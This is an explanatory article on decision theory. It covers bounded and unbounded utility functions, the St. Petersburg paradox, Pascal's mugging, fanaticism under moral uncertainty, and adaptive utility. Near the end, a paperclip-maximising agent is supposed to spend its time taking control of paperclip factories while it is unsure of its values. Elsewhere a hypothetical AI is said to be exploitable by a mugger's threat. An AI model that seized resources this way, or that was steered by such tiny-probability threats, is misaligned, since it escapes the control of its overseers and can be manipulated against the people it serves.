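# Uncertainty about whether one's own utility function is bounded

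## What is a bounded utility function, and what does it protect against?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. A utility function is bounded when all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers. Mathematicians and economists have proposed such limits since the eighteenth century, chiefly because an agent without one may have to stake everything it owns on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. An agent that is unsure whether its own utility function is bounded may lose this protection. Even if it is almost sure that its values have a limit, it can still give some small credence (the probability an agent gives to a claim) to their having none, and on one way of doing the calculation that small credence determines every choice. Contributors to online forums have argued about the problem since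 2008. Moral philosophers study the closely related question of how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct.

### Expected utility

To find the expected utility of a gamble, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the outcomes x₁, x₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and u is the utility function, then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

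Suppose that u counts lives saved, and that a risky rescue saves ten people with probability 0.3 and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected utility is 3, so the agent prefers it to saving two people for certain.

The numbers a utility function assigns need not measure anything the agent feels. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions (for instance, it can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle), then those preferences match the ranking of gambles by the expected value of some function. The preferences determine this function except for its zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that one can multiply the function by any positive constant and add any constant, and the new function will rank every gamble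 as the old one did. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32 without changing the temperature being measured.

Changing the zero or unit of a utility function cannot make a bounded function unbounded, so whether an agent's utilities have a limit is a real feature of its preferences. The numerical value of the limit is arbitrary on its own, because a function that stops at 1000 can be rescaled to stop at 1 and still represent the same preferences. Rescaling does preserve how many times larger the greatest possible gain is than some ordinary gain. Because each function's scale is arbitrary, numbers on two different utility functions can't be compared until someone fixes an exchange rate between them.

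### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

Two functions over the number n of happy lives make the contrast concrete:

L(n) = n

B(n) = 1000(1 − e^(−n/1000))

Under L, every life adds one unit. Under B, the first life adds 0.9995, and each further life adds slightly less than the one before. B keeps rising towards 1000 without reaching it, so it always ranks more lives above fewer.

| Happy lives, n | L(n) | B(n) |
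|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632.1 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 993.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 999.95 |

L is unbounded because, for any number you name, some population has a higher value. Yet L gives every population a finite value. People often confuse this kind of function with one that gives some single outcome infinite value, as in Pascal's wager. In the wager, eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite good. A comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an October 2025 forum post in favour of bounded utility, illustrates the difference with a count of paper clips. The count has no upper limit, but it is finite for every pile.

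Infinite values fall outside the standard theory, which allows only real numbers as utilities. They also violate continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If the possible prizes are one dollar, two dollars and something of infinite value, continuity requires that the agent find some gamble between the one-dollar prize and the infinite prize exactly as good as two dollars. No such gamble exists, because any chance of the infinite prize makes the gamble better than two dollars. An agent can therefore exclude infinite values altogether and still have L as its utility function, which is enough to cause all the problems that follow.

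### The St. Petersburg gamble

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the oldest of these problems in a letter of 1713. In the version used here, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The probability that this happens on toss k is 2^−k, and the prize is then 2^k happy lives. Under L, each possible value of k adds 2^−k × 2^k = 1 to the expected utility. Since k has no largest value, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds every finite number. An agent with L would therefore give up any guaranteed finite number of lives to play, even though it would have a three in four chance of winning at most four.

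Every prize in the gamble is finite, but the gamble's expected value is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher James Joyce on why this is awkward. The agent strictly prefers the gamble to each prize it could yield, so whatever it wins, it would have traded that prize for the chance to play.

Under B, the same gamble has an expected utility of about 10.1. The first toss contributes 0.999, the tenth contributes 0.63, and all the tosses from the fourteenth onwards together contribute 0.12. The sum converges because the probabilities keep halving while the utility of the prizes almost stops growing. An agent with B would swap the gamble for a guaranteed eleven lives.

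Gabriel Cramér proposed a limit of this kind in 1728, when he wrote that a sensible man gets no more out of a huge sum than out of ten or twenty million coins. He also suggested a weaker alternative, a square-root function, in which more money always adds utility but in shrinking amounts. Daniel Bernoulli published a similar proposal in 1738 using the logarithm. Both functions give the original gamble a finite value, but both are unbounded. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that one can bring the paradox back by raising the prizes enough to offset the diminishing returns. A piece on the economics website Econlib (2003) does this by replacing a prize of 1 with 5, a prize of 2 with 5² and a prize of 4 with 5⁴. The logarithm of 5^x is x times a constant, so the new gamble has infinite expected utility for a player with logarithmic utility. No schedule of prizes can bring the paradox back for an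 agent with B, because no gamble can be worth more than 1000 to it. To prevent the paradox for every schedule of prizes, the returns must diminish fast enough for total utility to have a ceiling.

The objection that nobody could ever pay out such prizes helps only if the agent is certain it is true. Richard Jeffrey raised this objection, calling anyone who offers the gamble a liar. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed that if the agent gives any credence above zero to the offer being genuine, an unbounded expectation multiplied by that credence is still unbounded.

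### Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg mugging

The St. Petersburg gamble needs infinitely many possible prizes, but Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that one large prize can cause a similar problem. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. The threat is absurdly improbable, but on the formal accounts of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky had in mind, the probability of a hypothesis depends on how long a description it needs, and the mugger's number has a very short description. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that a hypothetical AI that computed probabilities in this way would not dismiss the threat as a person would.

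*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) makes the arithmetic easier to follow with a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal's utility is unbounded and counts happy days of life, and the wallet is worth one such day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver the reward by magic at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. Once Pascal has named this figure, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18. The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. The offer involves no infinite quantities, as the mugger points out when Pascal wonders whether infinities have misled him.

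Now let Pascal value days as B values lives. No reward can be worth more than 1000, so the offer is worth at most 10^−16 × 1000 = 10^−13, and he keeps his wallet. The mugger heard Pascal's credence first and then raised the prize to match. Against B this soon stops working, since going from 5,000 days to any larger number adds less than seven units. More generally, an agent with B that starts with no lives will not give up one sure life for a less than one-in-a-thousand chance of any number of lives. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat instead of a promise, and against threats the agent needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. B's lower bound is 0, the value of a world with no happy lives.

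Tim Freeman combined the two puzzles in 2011 as the St. Petersburg mugging. He asked readers of the forum LessWrong to send him a dollar because he might, for all they knew, be a god. If he was, he would toss a coin until it came up heads and, after N tails, put the universe into a state worth at least d × 2^N to the sender, where d is a fixed positive amount. The chance of exactly N tails before the first head is (1/2)^(N+1), so each value of N adds at least d/2 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. Any credence above zero is enough, so Freeman could make everyone the same offer, whereas Bostrom's mugger had to fit his promise to Pascal's credence. The same reasoning applies to the next dollar, so the reader ought to send them all. Freeman said openly that the offer was false, and nobody had paid as of 7 June 2011. He meant it as an argument that readers who kept their money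 either had bounded utility or were not maximising expected utility, unless they could find a flaw.

The unbounded agent could reply that keeping the dollar also has infinite expected utility, because it might still send the dollar tomorrow, or might be pleasing some other god by keeping it. The calculation therefore doesn't favor paying. But this reply doesn't help much, because every option has infinite expected utility, so the calculation doesn't favor eating lunch when the agent is hungry either.

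Neither difficulty arises with B. If d is 1, Freeman would owe a universe worth 1,024 after ten tails, but no universe is worth that much under B. If he does the best he can from that point on, the entire game is worth less than six units. For a reader who gives the story one chance in a trillion of being true, it is worth less than 6 × 10^−12, so she keeps her dollar unless it is worth even less than that to her.

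There are other defences besides a bound. The Comte de Buffon suggested in 1777 that a sensible person ignores probabilities of one in 10,000 or less. Another option is to keep L and have credences that fall quickly as the numbers grow. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines an agent that values each planet at 1 and gives probability 2^−n to there being exactly n planets. Its utility function is unbounded, but the expected number of planets is 2. However, this agent must treat large numbers as improbable simply because they are large, even when they can be described briefly, and Yudkowsky's mugger exploits those short descriptions. With a bounded utility function, every gamble has a finite expected utility whatever the agent's credences are. This is a large part of the appeal of a bound, apart from the theorems that are said to make boundedness a requirement of rationality.

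### How high the limit is, and what it costs

A very high limit protects against much less. If we replace the 1000 in B with 10^30 in both places, so that the first life is still worth about 1, the value of the St. Petersburg gamble rises only from about 10 to about 100. But Bostrom's mugger succeeds again. A reward of 10^18 days is so far below the new limit that the function is practically a straight line up to that point, so the offer is worth about 100 days and requires giving up only one. An agent that has Pascal's credence of 10^−16 and must give up one day to accept can be sure of refusing every offer only if its limit is no higher than about 10^16.

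A low limit also makes an agent nearly indifferent to vast further gains once things are going well. Suppose 10,000 happy lives are secure. An agent with B can keep them or take a gamble with a 99.995 per cent chance of ten billion happy lives and a 0.005 per cent chance of none. Under B, the secure world has a utility of 999.9546 and the gamble has an expected utility of 999.95, so the agent declines to make the population a million times larger because of a risk of one in 20,000. Most people would find that far too timid. L is hardly better here, since an agent with L would take the same gamble at any chance of success above one in a million.

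How bad this is depends partly on what one thinks utility is. If the function only summarizes the agent's preferences between gambles, the flat stretch near the limit is just a reluctance to take risks, and the agent still prefers ten billion lives to 10,000 when both are certain. The problem is worse for those who think utility measures how good outcomes are, because on their view the extra lives add almost no goodness. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* accepts something close to this because, when its author tries to imagine better and better utopias, the improvements seem to approach an optimum instead of continuing at the same rate. A critic in the comments replies that an agent nearing its maximum would have to care less and less about each new thing, and calls the end state "utility death". The critic also asks where the limit is, arguing that a limit at some practical figure looks like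 plain insensitivity to scale, while one so large that it has to be written in up-arrow notation would be no different in practice from having no limit. The author replies that the limit is well above anything they hope for humanity, though not wildly above it.

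## How does doubt about the bound bring the problem back?

An agent that is certain its utility function is B can ignore the mugger. Suppose instead that it is only almost certain. It gives a credence of 0.999999 to B and one in a million to L, the function that adds one unit for every happy life. To allow for both possibilities, it might score each outcome with each function, multiply each score by its credence in that function, and add. This gives a mixture:

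M(n) = 0.999999 × B(n) + 0.000001 × L(n)

B's share of the sum never reaches 1000. L's share is negligible for ordinary numbers of lives, but it reaches 1000 at a billion lives and keeps growing. M is therefore unbounded, even though the agent is almost certain that its utility function is bounded. When the stakes are high enough, an agent that maximises the expected value of M acts much as if B were not in the sum.

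### The argument on the forums

In a 2008 comment thread, someone raised an early version of the argument, observing that people can't discover their utility functions by introspection. The commenter asked whether people who are not absolutely certain that theirs is bounded should simply assume that it isn't, since much more is at stake if it isn't. Another participant had been worrying about the same thing. Yudkowsky's story of the mugger had persuaded this participant that their own utility function was probably bounded, but this hadn't changed how they lived. They added that someone giving instructions to an artificial general intelligence might not be able to leave the matter so vague.

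Doubt about the bound changes an agent's choice only when a prize is large enough to make up for the agent's low credence in L. Offered either 2,000 lives for certain or an even chance of 10,000, an agent with the mixture M takes the 2,000, as B recommends, although L favours the gamble.

In 2011, a reader sharpened the argument in a comment on Tim Freeman's St. Petersburg mugging. Freeman had allowed that people with bounded utility could refuse to pay, but the reader replied that he had forgotten "goal uncertainty" and that his case was stronger than he realised. The reader's point was that anyone who gives even a minute credence to having an unbounded utility function must multiply that credence by an infinite payoff, and the product is still infinite. The reader added that 1 is not a probability, so nobody could be certain enough of a bound to justify refusing. This remark relies on what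 philosophers call regularity, the principle that no possible claim should get a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

In *All of Armok_GoB's Comments + Replies*, Armok_GoB made the same point to another forum user, Ghatanathoah, arguing that people who say their utility function is "probably" of some kind have already admitted uncertainty about it. Ghatanathoah replied that the calculation assumes the unbounded function's measure of the stakes. This objection has become central to the dispute.

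In another LessWrong discussion, someone recommended a bounded utility function as a simple cure for Pascal's mugging. A reply pointed out that even solid evidence for a bound leaves some chance that the function has no bound, or has one much higher than the agent supposed. The mugger only has to increase the threat to compensate. The possibility of a higher bound means that an agent can get into trouble without considering any unbounded function.

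### The same problem for moral theories

The problem arises in the study of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. On one prominent view, each theory measures the choiceworthiness of an option, meaning the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. One should then maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each theory's measure by one's credence in the theory and choosing the option with the highest total. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this rule lets theories with enormous stakes determine the choice, and illustrates this with two theories and two options.

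| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

The agent is almost certain that the first option is better, yet the rule selects the second. The fanatical theory contributes 10 to the second option's total, twice as much as the moderate theory does.

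Baker argues that we can't solve the problem by insisting that every moral theory have a limit on choiceworthiness, because some serious theories have none. On total welfarism, for example, each additional being whose life goes equally well makes the world better by the same amount, however many there are already. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton's remark that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that their well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. A defender of bounds could write down a version of the theory in which extra lives count for less and less, but the agent would still have some credence in the original version. Baker also doubts that anyone can be certain that rationality itself excludes unbounded functions.

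The agent could instead put the limit on its own attitude to choiceworthiness. Baker tries this with a function that follows choiceworthiness closely at first and levels off at 100. The million shrinks to 100, the first option scores 9.97 and the second about 5, so the agent does what the moderate theory recommends. But the agent can also doubt that it ought to be so averse to risk. It must then divide its credence between the rule with the limit and the rule without one. As the fanatical theory's stakes rise, the second option's score keeps growing under the unlimited rule but barely changes under the limited one. Baker doesn't conclude that the agent should follow the unlimited rule, because there is no agreed way to settle uncertainty at this level. However, anyone who favors the limited rule must do so even when the stakes look infinitely greater under the unlimited one.

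### Deals A, B and C

A blogger who accepts fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of an enormous value can outweigh any sure moderate good, put the argument in the form of three deals in late 2025. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that value is bounded, and can choose one of the following (Deal B has nothing to do with the function B):

- Deal A: 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
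- Deal B: 10 billion units of value if value is unbounded.
- Deal C: a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded. A googol is 10^100.

Deal B seems better than Deal A because it pays 200,000 times as much with the same probability. Deal C is better than Deal B because both pay only if value is unbounded, and in that case any chance of infinite value is better than 10 billion units. If preferences are transitive, Deal C is therefore also better than Deal A, and the agent should take it. The blogger concludes that a person who is unsure about fanaticism should mostly behave like a fanatic. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to give up transitivity or prefer Deal A to Deal B.

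Deal C uses an infinitely valuable outcome, which many agents with unbounded utility functions would refuse to recognise, but the argument also works with a finite value such as 10^120 units. If value is unbounded, a one-in-a-googol chance of 10^120 units has an expected value of 10^20 units, ten billion times what Deal B gives.

Lowering the credence in fanaticism from one half doesn't help much either. The blogger imagines someone who puts it at one in 10 billion and gets a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if fanaticism is true. The overall probability of the reward is then 10^−110. Another of the blogger's deals already beats all the finite ones with a far lower overall probability, a quarter of one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol zeros). Credence in a theory and probability within the theory multiply, so a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of the other.

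The step from Deal A to Deal B needs more defence than it gets. The blogger asks why the existence of a limit should change how much one cares about a fixed quantity of value, and compares the agent to someone who wants as many apples as possible and is unsure whether the universe can hold more than 100 trillion. That person should pay most attention to the possibility of unlimited apples. But an apple counts for the same amount in either universe, and only the possible number of apples is in doubt. With B and L, the number of lives can be unlimited on both functions, and the agent is unsure how much the later lives count. Comparing 50,000 units with 10 billion assumes that the units are the same size, which is built into the apple example but needs an argument for B and L.

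Baker and the blogger give much the same argument, which the blogger takes as a reason to act on fanatical theories. Baker instead thinks the results are so absurd that they count against maximising expected choiceworthiness, and in favour of rivals that don't add up the theories' valuations.

### What the argument assumes

Put in terms of utility functions, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent has some credence above zero that its utility function is unbounded.
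2. It should choose the option with the highest expected value on the mixture of its candidate utility functions, each weighted by its credence in that candidate.
3. The candidates share a scale, so a fixed number of units on one counts as one unit on another.
4. The agent faces a gamble with a large enough prize, given its probability, for the unbounded candidate to outweigh the others.

The first premise can be true even if the agent has overwhelming evidence for a bound. An agent can deny it only by giving the unbounded functions a credence of exactly zero, and people who accept regularity think it is a mistake to give zero credence to any claim that could possibly be true.

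Supporters of the second premise usually appeal to how a sensible person treats uncertainty about facts. The blogger argues that a 50 per cent chance that animal suffering isn't bad should affect our choices just as a 50 per cent chance that animals don't suffer would. If that is right, an agent unsure which utility function is correct should average over the candidates as it averages over the possible results of a coin toss. The comparison has some force, but the values given by two candidate functions have no common source unless the third premise provides one, as a single utility function does for the outcomes of a coin toss.

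For moral theories, Baker grants the third premise for the sake of argument, using William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's idea that many theories measure choiceworthiness on a universal scale. In the mixture M, one unit of B counts as one unit of L. This exchange rate seems natural because both functions add about one unit for the first life, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If a unit of L counted for a billionth as much, a prize a billion times larger would have the same effect under L. The premise therefore requires only some fixed rate above zero.

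The gamble in the fourth premise need not come from a mugger. One forum user imagined a donation to a corrupt charity for kittens with non-existent diseases. The money buys hallucinogens, and a child finds them and, while high, builds a machine that can perform infinitely many computations. The machine then simulates infinitely many infinitely large cheesecakes, which turn out to have enormous utility. The user argued that no outcome is literally impossible, so even a pointless donation has some chance of a vast payoff. When somebody asked who had said their utility function was unbounded, another participant replied that people had only said one can't be infinitely confident of a bound.

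An agent can still resist the fourth premise if its probabilities fall faster than the prizes grow. One reader of Freeman's offer suggested assigning probability 4^−N to Freeman being able to grant 2^N units of utility. A promise of 2^N units is then worth at most 2^−N, so a bigger promise is worth less. The reader accepted that this assigns probability zero to Freeman's power being unlimited, and saw no reason to avoid a zero for an infinite claim. But this defence relies on the agent's beliefs about the world, so the agent no longer needs the bound for this purpose.

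### A gamble with a finite prize

Suppose the agent with M can either save ten lives for certain or take a gamble with a 10^−12 chance of creating 10^21 happy lives and no lives otherwise. For the sure option, B gives 9.95 and L gives 10, so the mixture gives about 9.95. For the gamble, B gives at most 10^−12 × 1000 = 10^−9, which is negligible. L gives 10^−12 × 10^21 = 10^9, and multiplying this by the 10^−6 credence in L leaves 1000. Under M, the gamble is therefore worth about a hundred times as much as saving the ten lives.

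The agent might decide that its credence in L should be only 10^−9. The gamble is then worth about 1, and the sure option is better. But if the prize rises to 10^24 lives, the gamble is worth 1000 again.

| Credence in L | Prize, at a chance of 10^−12 | Value of the gamble | Value of ten sure lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 10^21 lives | about 1000 | about 9.95 |
| 10^−9 | 10^21 lives | about 1 | about 9.95 |
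| 10^−9 | 10^24 lives | about 1000 | about 9.95 |

If q is the agent's credence in L, p the chance of winning and N the number of lives in the prize, the gamble wins roughly when

q × p × N > 9.95

A low enough q keeps the agent safe from a given prize, but a large enough N defeats any given q above zero, provided that p doesn't fall as N rises. The mugger who took Pascal's wallet could use the same method. If Pascal values days as M values lives, then at his credence of 10^−16 the original offer of 10^18 days adds only about 0.0001 to M, so he keeps his wallet. An offer of 10^24 days adds 100. Pascal's confidence in the bound has forced the mugger to promise a million times as much, which is no harder for him to do.

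L grows in a straight line, but a function that grows much more slowly has the same effect. Armok_GoB admitted to probably having unbounded but very slowly growing values for several things. Suppose the second candidate is the natural logarithm of n + 1, with a credence of 10^−6. If the chance of winning the prize is 10^−12, the prize must now be about e^(10^19) lives for the gamble to have the higher expected utility. That number has more than four quintillion digits, but it is tiny compared with the 3^^^^3 people in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging.

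The reply on LessWrong also mentioned a bound higher than the agent expected. Let H be the version of B with a limit of 10^30. At 10^21 lives, H is almost exactly equal to L, so a credence of 10^−6 in H makes the first gamble worth about 1000, as before. Unlike L, H gives the agent some protection. If the agent's credence in H is only 10^−20, no prize offered at a chance of 10^−12 can add more than 0.01 to the gamble's expected value.

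Higher bounds are hard to dismiss if the candidates share a scale. On the universal scale that Baker grants, every moral theory has amplifications. These are theories that agree with it about what to do and why, but multiply all its stakes by some number. Baker argues that we can't know that all the extreme amplifications are false, because a theory and its amplifications do equally well on every test except raw intuition. If the original theory has a limit of 1000, an amplification that multiplies its stakes by 10^27 has a limit of 10^30.

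### A gamble with infinite expected value

In the St. Petersburg gamble, the prize doesn't need to be adjusted to the agent's credence. Each toss adds 1 to the gamble's expected value under L, so it adds q to the mixture when the agent's credence in L is q. B's contribution to the total stays at about 10.1.

If q is 10^−6, the first million tosses add 1 through L, and the first billion add 1000. If q is 10^−9, it takes a trillion tosses to add 1000. But there is no last toss, so the sum exceeds every finite number in both cases, as it would even if q were 10^−100. In the finite case, an agent with low enough credence in L could turn down any given offer, but this single offer is better than any guaranteed number of lives for every agent with positive credence in L.

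Doubt about whether the offer is genuine doesn't solve the problem either, since it only multiplies q by another number above zero. The problem also remains if we use limits instead of treating infinity as an ordinary number, although Armok_GoB remarked that infinity isn't one and that using limits makes the problem go away. If we count only the first hundred tosses, then the first thousand, and so on, the gamble's value eventually passes that of any guaranteed number of lives and stays above it. Even a version that ended after a billion tosses, paying nothing if no head had appeared, would be worth about 1,010 to an agent with a credence of 10^−6 in L.

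Refusing the full gamble can also have infinite expected value, as with Freeman's dollar, so the agent may be unable to rank its options.

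## What is an agent doubting when it doubts its own utility function?

The argument assumes an agent has some credence that its utility function is unbounded. What the agent is unsure about depends on what a utility function is. If the function only summarises the agent's preferences, the agent is unsure about its own preferences. If the function is supposed to measure how good outcomes really are, the agent could know its preferences perfectly and still be unsure whether the function is bounded. The case for taking the gamble is much stronger on some of these views than on others.

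### Imperfect self-knowledge

On von Neumann and Morgenstern's account, an agent's preferences between gambles determine its utility function. An agent that can consistently compare any two gambles therefore has a utility function, whatever it believes about that function.

Suppose the agent's preferences match B, so it prefers saving ten lives for certain to a 10^−12 chance of creating 10^21 lives. It may also have a one-in-a-million credence that its preferences match L, but having that credence doesn't change its preferences. If the agent calculates with M and takes the gamble, either it chose the option it likes less because it was wrong about its own preferences, or it really prefers the gamble and its preferences never matched B.

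The argument therefore fails for an agent with complete and consistent preferences. Its utility function summarises those preferences, which already include a ranking of these two options, so doubt about the function cannot change that ranking.

Real people are in a worse position. They can learn almost nothing about a bound from their everyday choices, because L and a version of B with a limit of 10^30 lead to the same choice in practically every decision a person will ever face. Most people probably have no settled preference about 10^21 lives. If so, their preferences are incomplete, and they don't yet have a single utility function to be uncertain about. They have to form a preference, and they may reasonably want to form the right one.

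### Learning what one likes

In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed an economic model of someone who doesn't yet know their own utilities, which they called adaptive utility. They explain in *Adaptive Utility* (1987) that the usual theory lets people revise their probabilities when they learn something new, but has no way for them to revise their utilities. Yet people often find out what they like by trying it.

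Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, uses the example of a shopper who must buy either an apple or a banana for lunch. She has eaten many apples but has never tasted a banana. Houlding represents what she doesn't know by a "state of mind", written θ. Each value of θ stands for one set of preferences that might truly be hers. She can't choose which value is correct, and the correct value doesn't change. Only her beliefs about it change, as she tastes things or hears from friends. The adaptive utility of a reward r is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by her credences:

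au(r) = P(θ₁) × u(r | θ₁) + P(θ₂) × u(r | θ₂) + …

Here u(r | θ₁) is the utility that r has for her if θ₁ is correct.

Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and she thinks a banana is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.2. The banana's adaptive utility is 0.55, so if she will buy only one lunch, she should buy the apple. If she will buy ten, she should start with a banana. Half the time she will like it and eat bananas every day, for a total of 9. Otherwise she will go back to apples after one bad lunch, for a total of 5.6. The average is 7.3, against 6 for ten apples. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early exploration as an investment that yields information.

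Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Houlding reports a study in which Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane analysed three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 households in the United States. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever currently seems best.

The mixture M has the form of an adaptive utility function with two states of mind, one for B and one for L. Houlding notes that in a single decision, the agent chooses exactly as it would if the average over its states of mind were its known utility function. He calls this average the agent's actual utility function but denies that it represents the agent's true preferences. An agent that maximises M therefore need not doubt that M, which is unbounded, is the function that ranks its options. Its doubt is about some further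 set of true preferences.

However, the model gives the argument less support than this suggests. Houlding puts the candidates on a common scale by assigning 1 to the best combination of a reward and a state of mind, 0 to the worst, and values in between to everything else. L has no best outcome, so this method doesn't work for it. The shopper can also settle her doubt by eating a banana, but nobody can sample 10^21 happy lives to find out how much they like them. And if an agent chooses as M recommends in every situation, it isn't obvious what fact would make its real preferences match B or L.

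### Unfinished reflection

One possible answer is that an agent's real preferences are those it would have after thinking everything through. An agent that currently leans towards B could then be unsure what it would prefer after more thought. For example, it might decide that its indifference to the ten-thousandth life was a failure of imagination.

London and Mohseni (2025) formally model reflection on one's values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each sees a choice between dividing the orange and fighting over it. When they think about why they want it, they realise there are several ways to divide it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they care about most.

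In the model, reflection splits an option into more specific versions, which may differ in value. London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle requires the agent to value an option now exactly as much as it expects to value it after reflection. If the arborist expects to value sharing more once she has thought about it, she should already value it more.

Reflection can still be worthwhile for an agent that obeys this principle. Suppose the arborist values sharing at 10. She expects to discover that one way of sharing is worth 14 and another is worth 6, and for now she thinks either is equally likely to come about. The average is 10, as the principle requires. But once she can tell the two apart, she can propose the one worth 14. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, stopping to refine one's values has positive expected utility. They conclude that a rational agent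 should refine its values before maximising.

Applying the same principle to the bound gives the mixture. Suppose an agent facing the gamble with a 10^−12 chance of 10^21 lives gives a one-in-a-million credence to ending up with L after reflection and otherwise expects to end up with B. Its expected valuation of the gamble is then about 1000, the same as M's, so it should value the gamble at about 1000 now and prefer it to the ten sure lives. The argument therefore still works on this view, provided the principle holds and the valuations the agent might reach are all on one scale.

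The principle only says that the current and expected valuations must match, so an agent that is confident the gamble is worth less than ten lives could revise its expectations instead. It could decide that it is less likely to end up with L, or that a unit of L should count for less. This works for any one gamble, but a mugger can always raise the prize again, so the agent would eventually have to give up the principle for gambles of this kind or rule out L altogether.

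The argument has two other limits. If the decision can wait and thinking takes little effort, the agent should finish thinking and act on the result, so the mixture matters only when it must choose sooner. There may also be no result to wait for. London and Mohseni cite Isaac Levi's distinction between people who haven't had time to reconcile their values and people whose values have no unique trade-off. If there is no fact about how the agent would trade ten sure lives against a tiny chance of 10^21, it can't form an expectation of what that trade-off will be. The changes that London and Mohseni model also come from the agent making its existing commitments more precise, but deciding whether the billionth life counts as much as the first may be more like taking on a new commitment.

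### Doubt about what is valuable

An agent could also know exactly what it prefers, have finished deliberating, and still be wrong about what is good. If utility is supposed to reflect correct values, doubt about whether it is bounded is a kind of moral uncertainty. Baker's moderate and fanatical theories illustrate this problem. The argument is strongest here because no fact about the agent's preferences can settle whether utility is bounded.

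Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows why it is hard to be confident that value has a limit. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

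An agent that values years as L values lives accepts every trade, while one that values them as B values lives accepts only the first four. It then has a 99.6 per cent chance of 10,000 years, worth 995.96. The fifth trade would give it a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years, worth 995.01, so it refuses. It would also refuse any larger number of years at that probability.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it will give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough reward. They call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a reward, no matter how much the reward increases. They prove that every theory must be reckless or timid unless it gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A theory that ranks prospects by expected value is reckless if value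 has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

Since both kinds of theory have implausible consequences, a thoughtful agent is unlikely to be certain of either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if the agent handles this doubt by maximising expected utility, any credence in recklessness will make the agent reckless. They regard this as a puzzle for people who favour expected utility theory, and mention that other approaches to uncertainty about values avoid it.

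This kind of doubt matters only to an agent that cares about being morally right. An agent that simply wants whatever B ranks highly can agree that B may be morally mistaken and keep choosing as before. If the agent does care, its preferences between outcomes depend on which moral theory is true, so it resembles an agent whose values depend on an ordinary fact that it doesn't know.

### Values that depend on an unknown fact

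Imagine an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible if a certain coin fell heads, and as few as possible if it fell tails. It hasn't seen the coin. One could say that it doesn't know whether its utility function is n or −n, where n is the number of paperclips. But it has a single, stable function that takes both the paperclips and the coin into account:

U(n, heads) = n

U(n, tails) = −n

The agent knows this function completely. All it doesn't know is how the coin fell.

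Forum users who discussed an example like this asked what difference the uncertainty makes. Suppose a paperclip is worth 1 to the agent if the coin landed heads and −1 if it landed tails, and the agent thinks heads has a probability of 0.51. One button makes a paperclip and another destroys one. Each new paperclip has an expected utility of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the agent presses the first button every time, just as it would if it were certain of heads. It doesn't hedge by making 51 paperclips for every 49 it destroys. The uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can learn more. If it will see the coin tomorrow, it may wait, or spend today taking control of the paperclip factories, which will be useful either way.

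Decision theorists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of a reward depends on what else is true. Houlding's example is a gambler who would rather win £100 by backing the racehorse Red Rum than by backing Desert Orchid, because he likes Red Rum more. Houlding adds that in a one-off decision, an adaptive utility function can be seen as a special case of state-dependent utility, where the unknown state is the agent's own state of mind.

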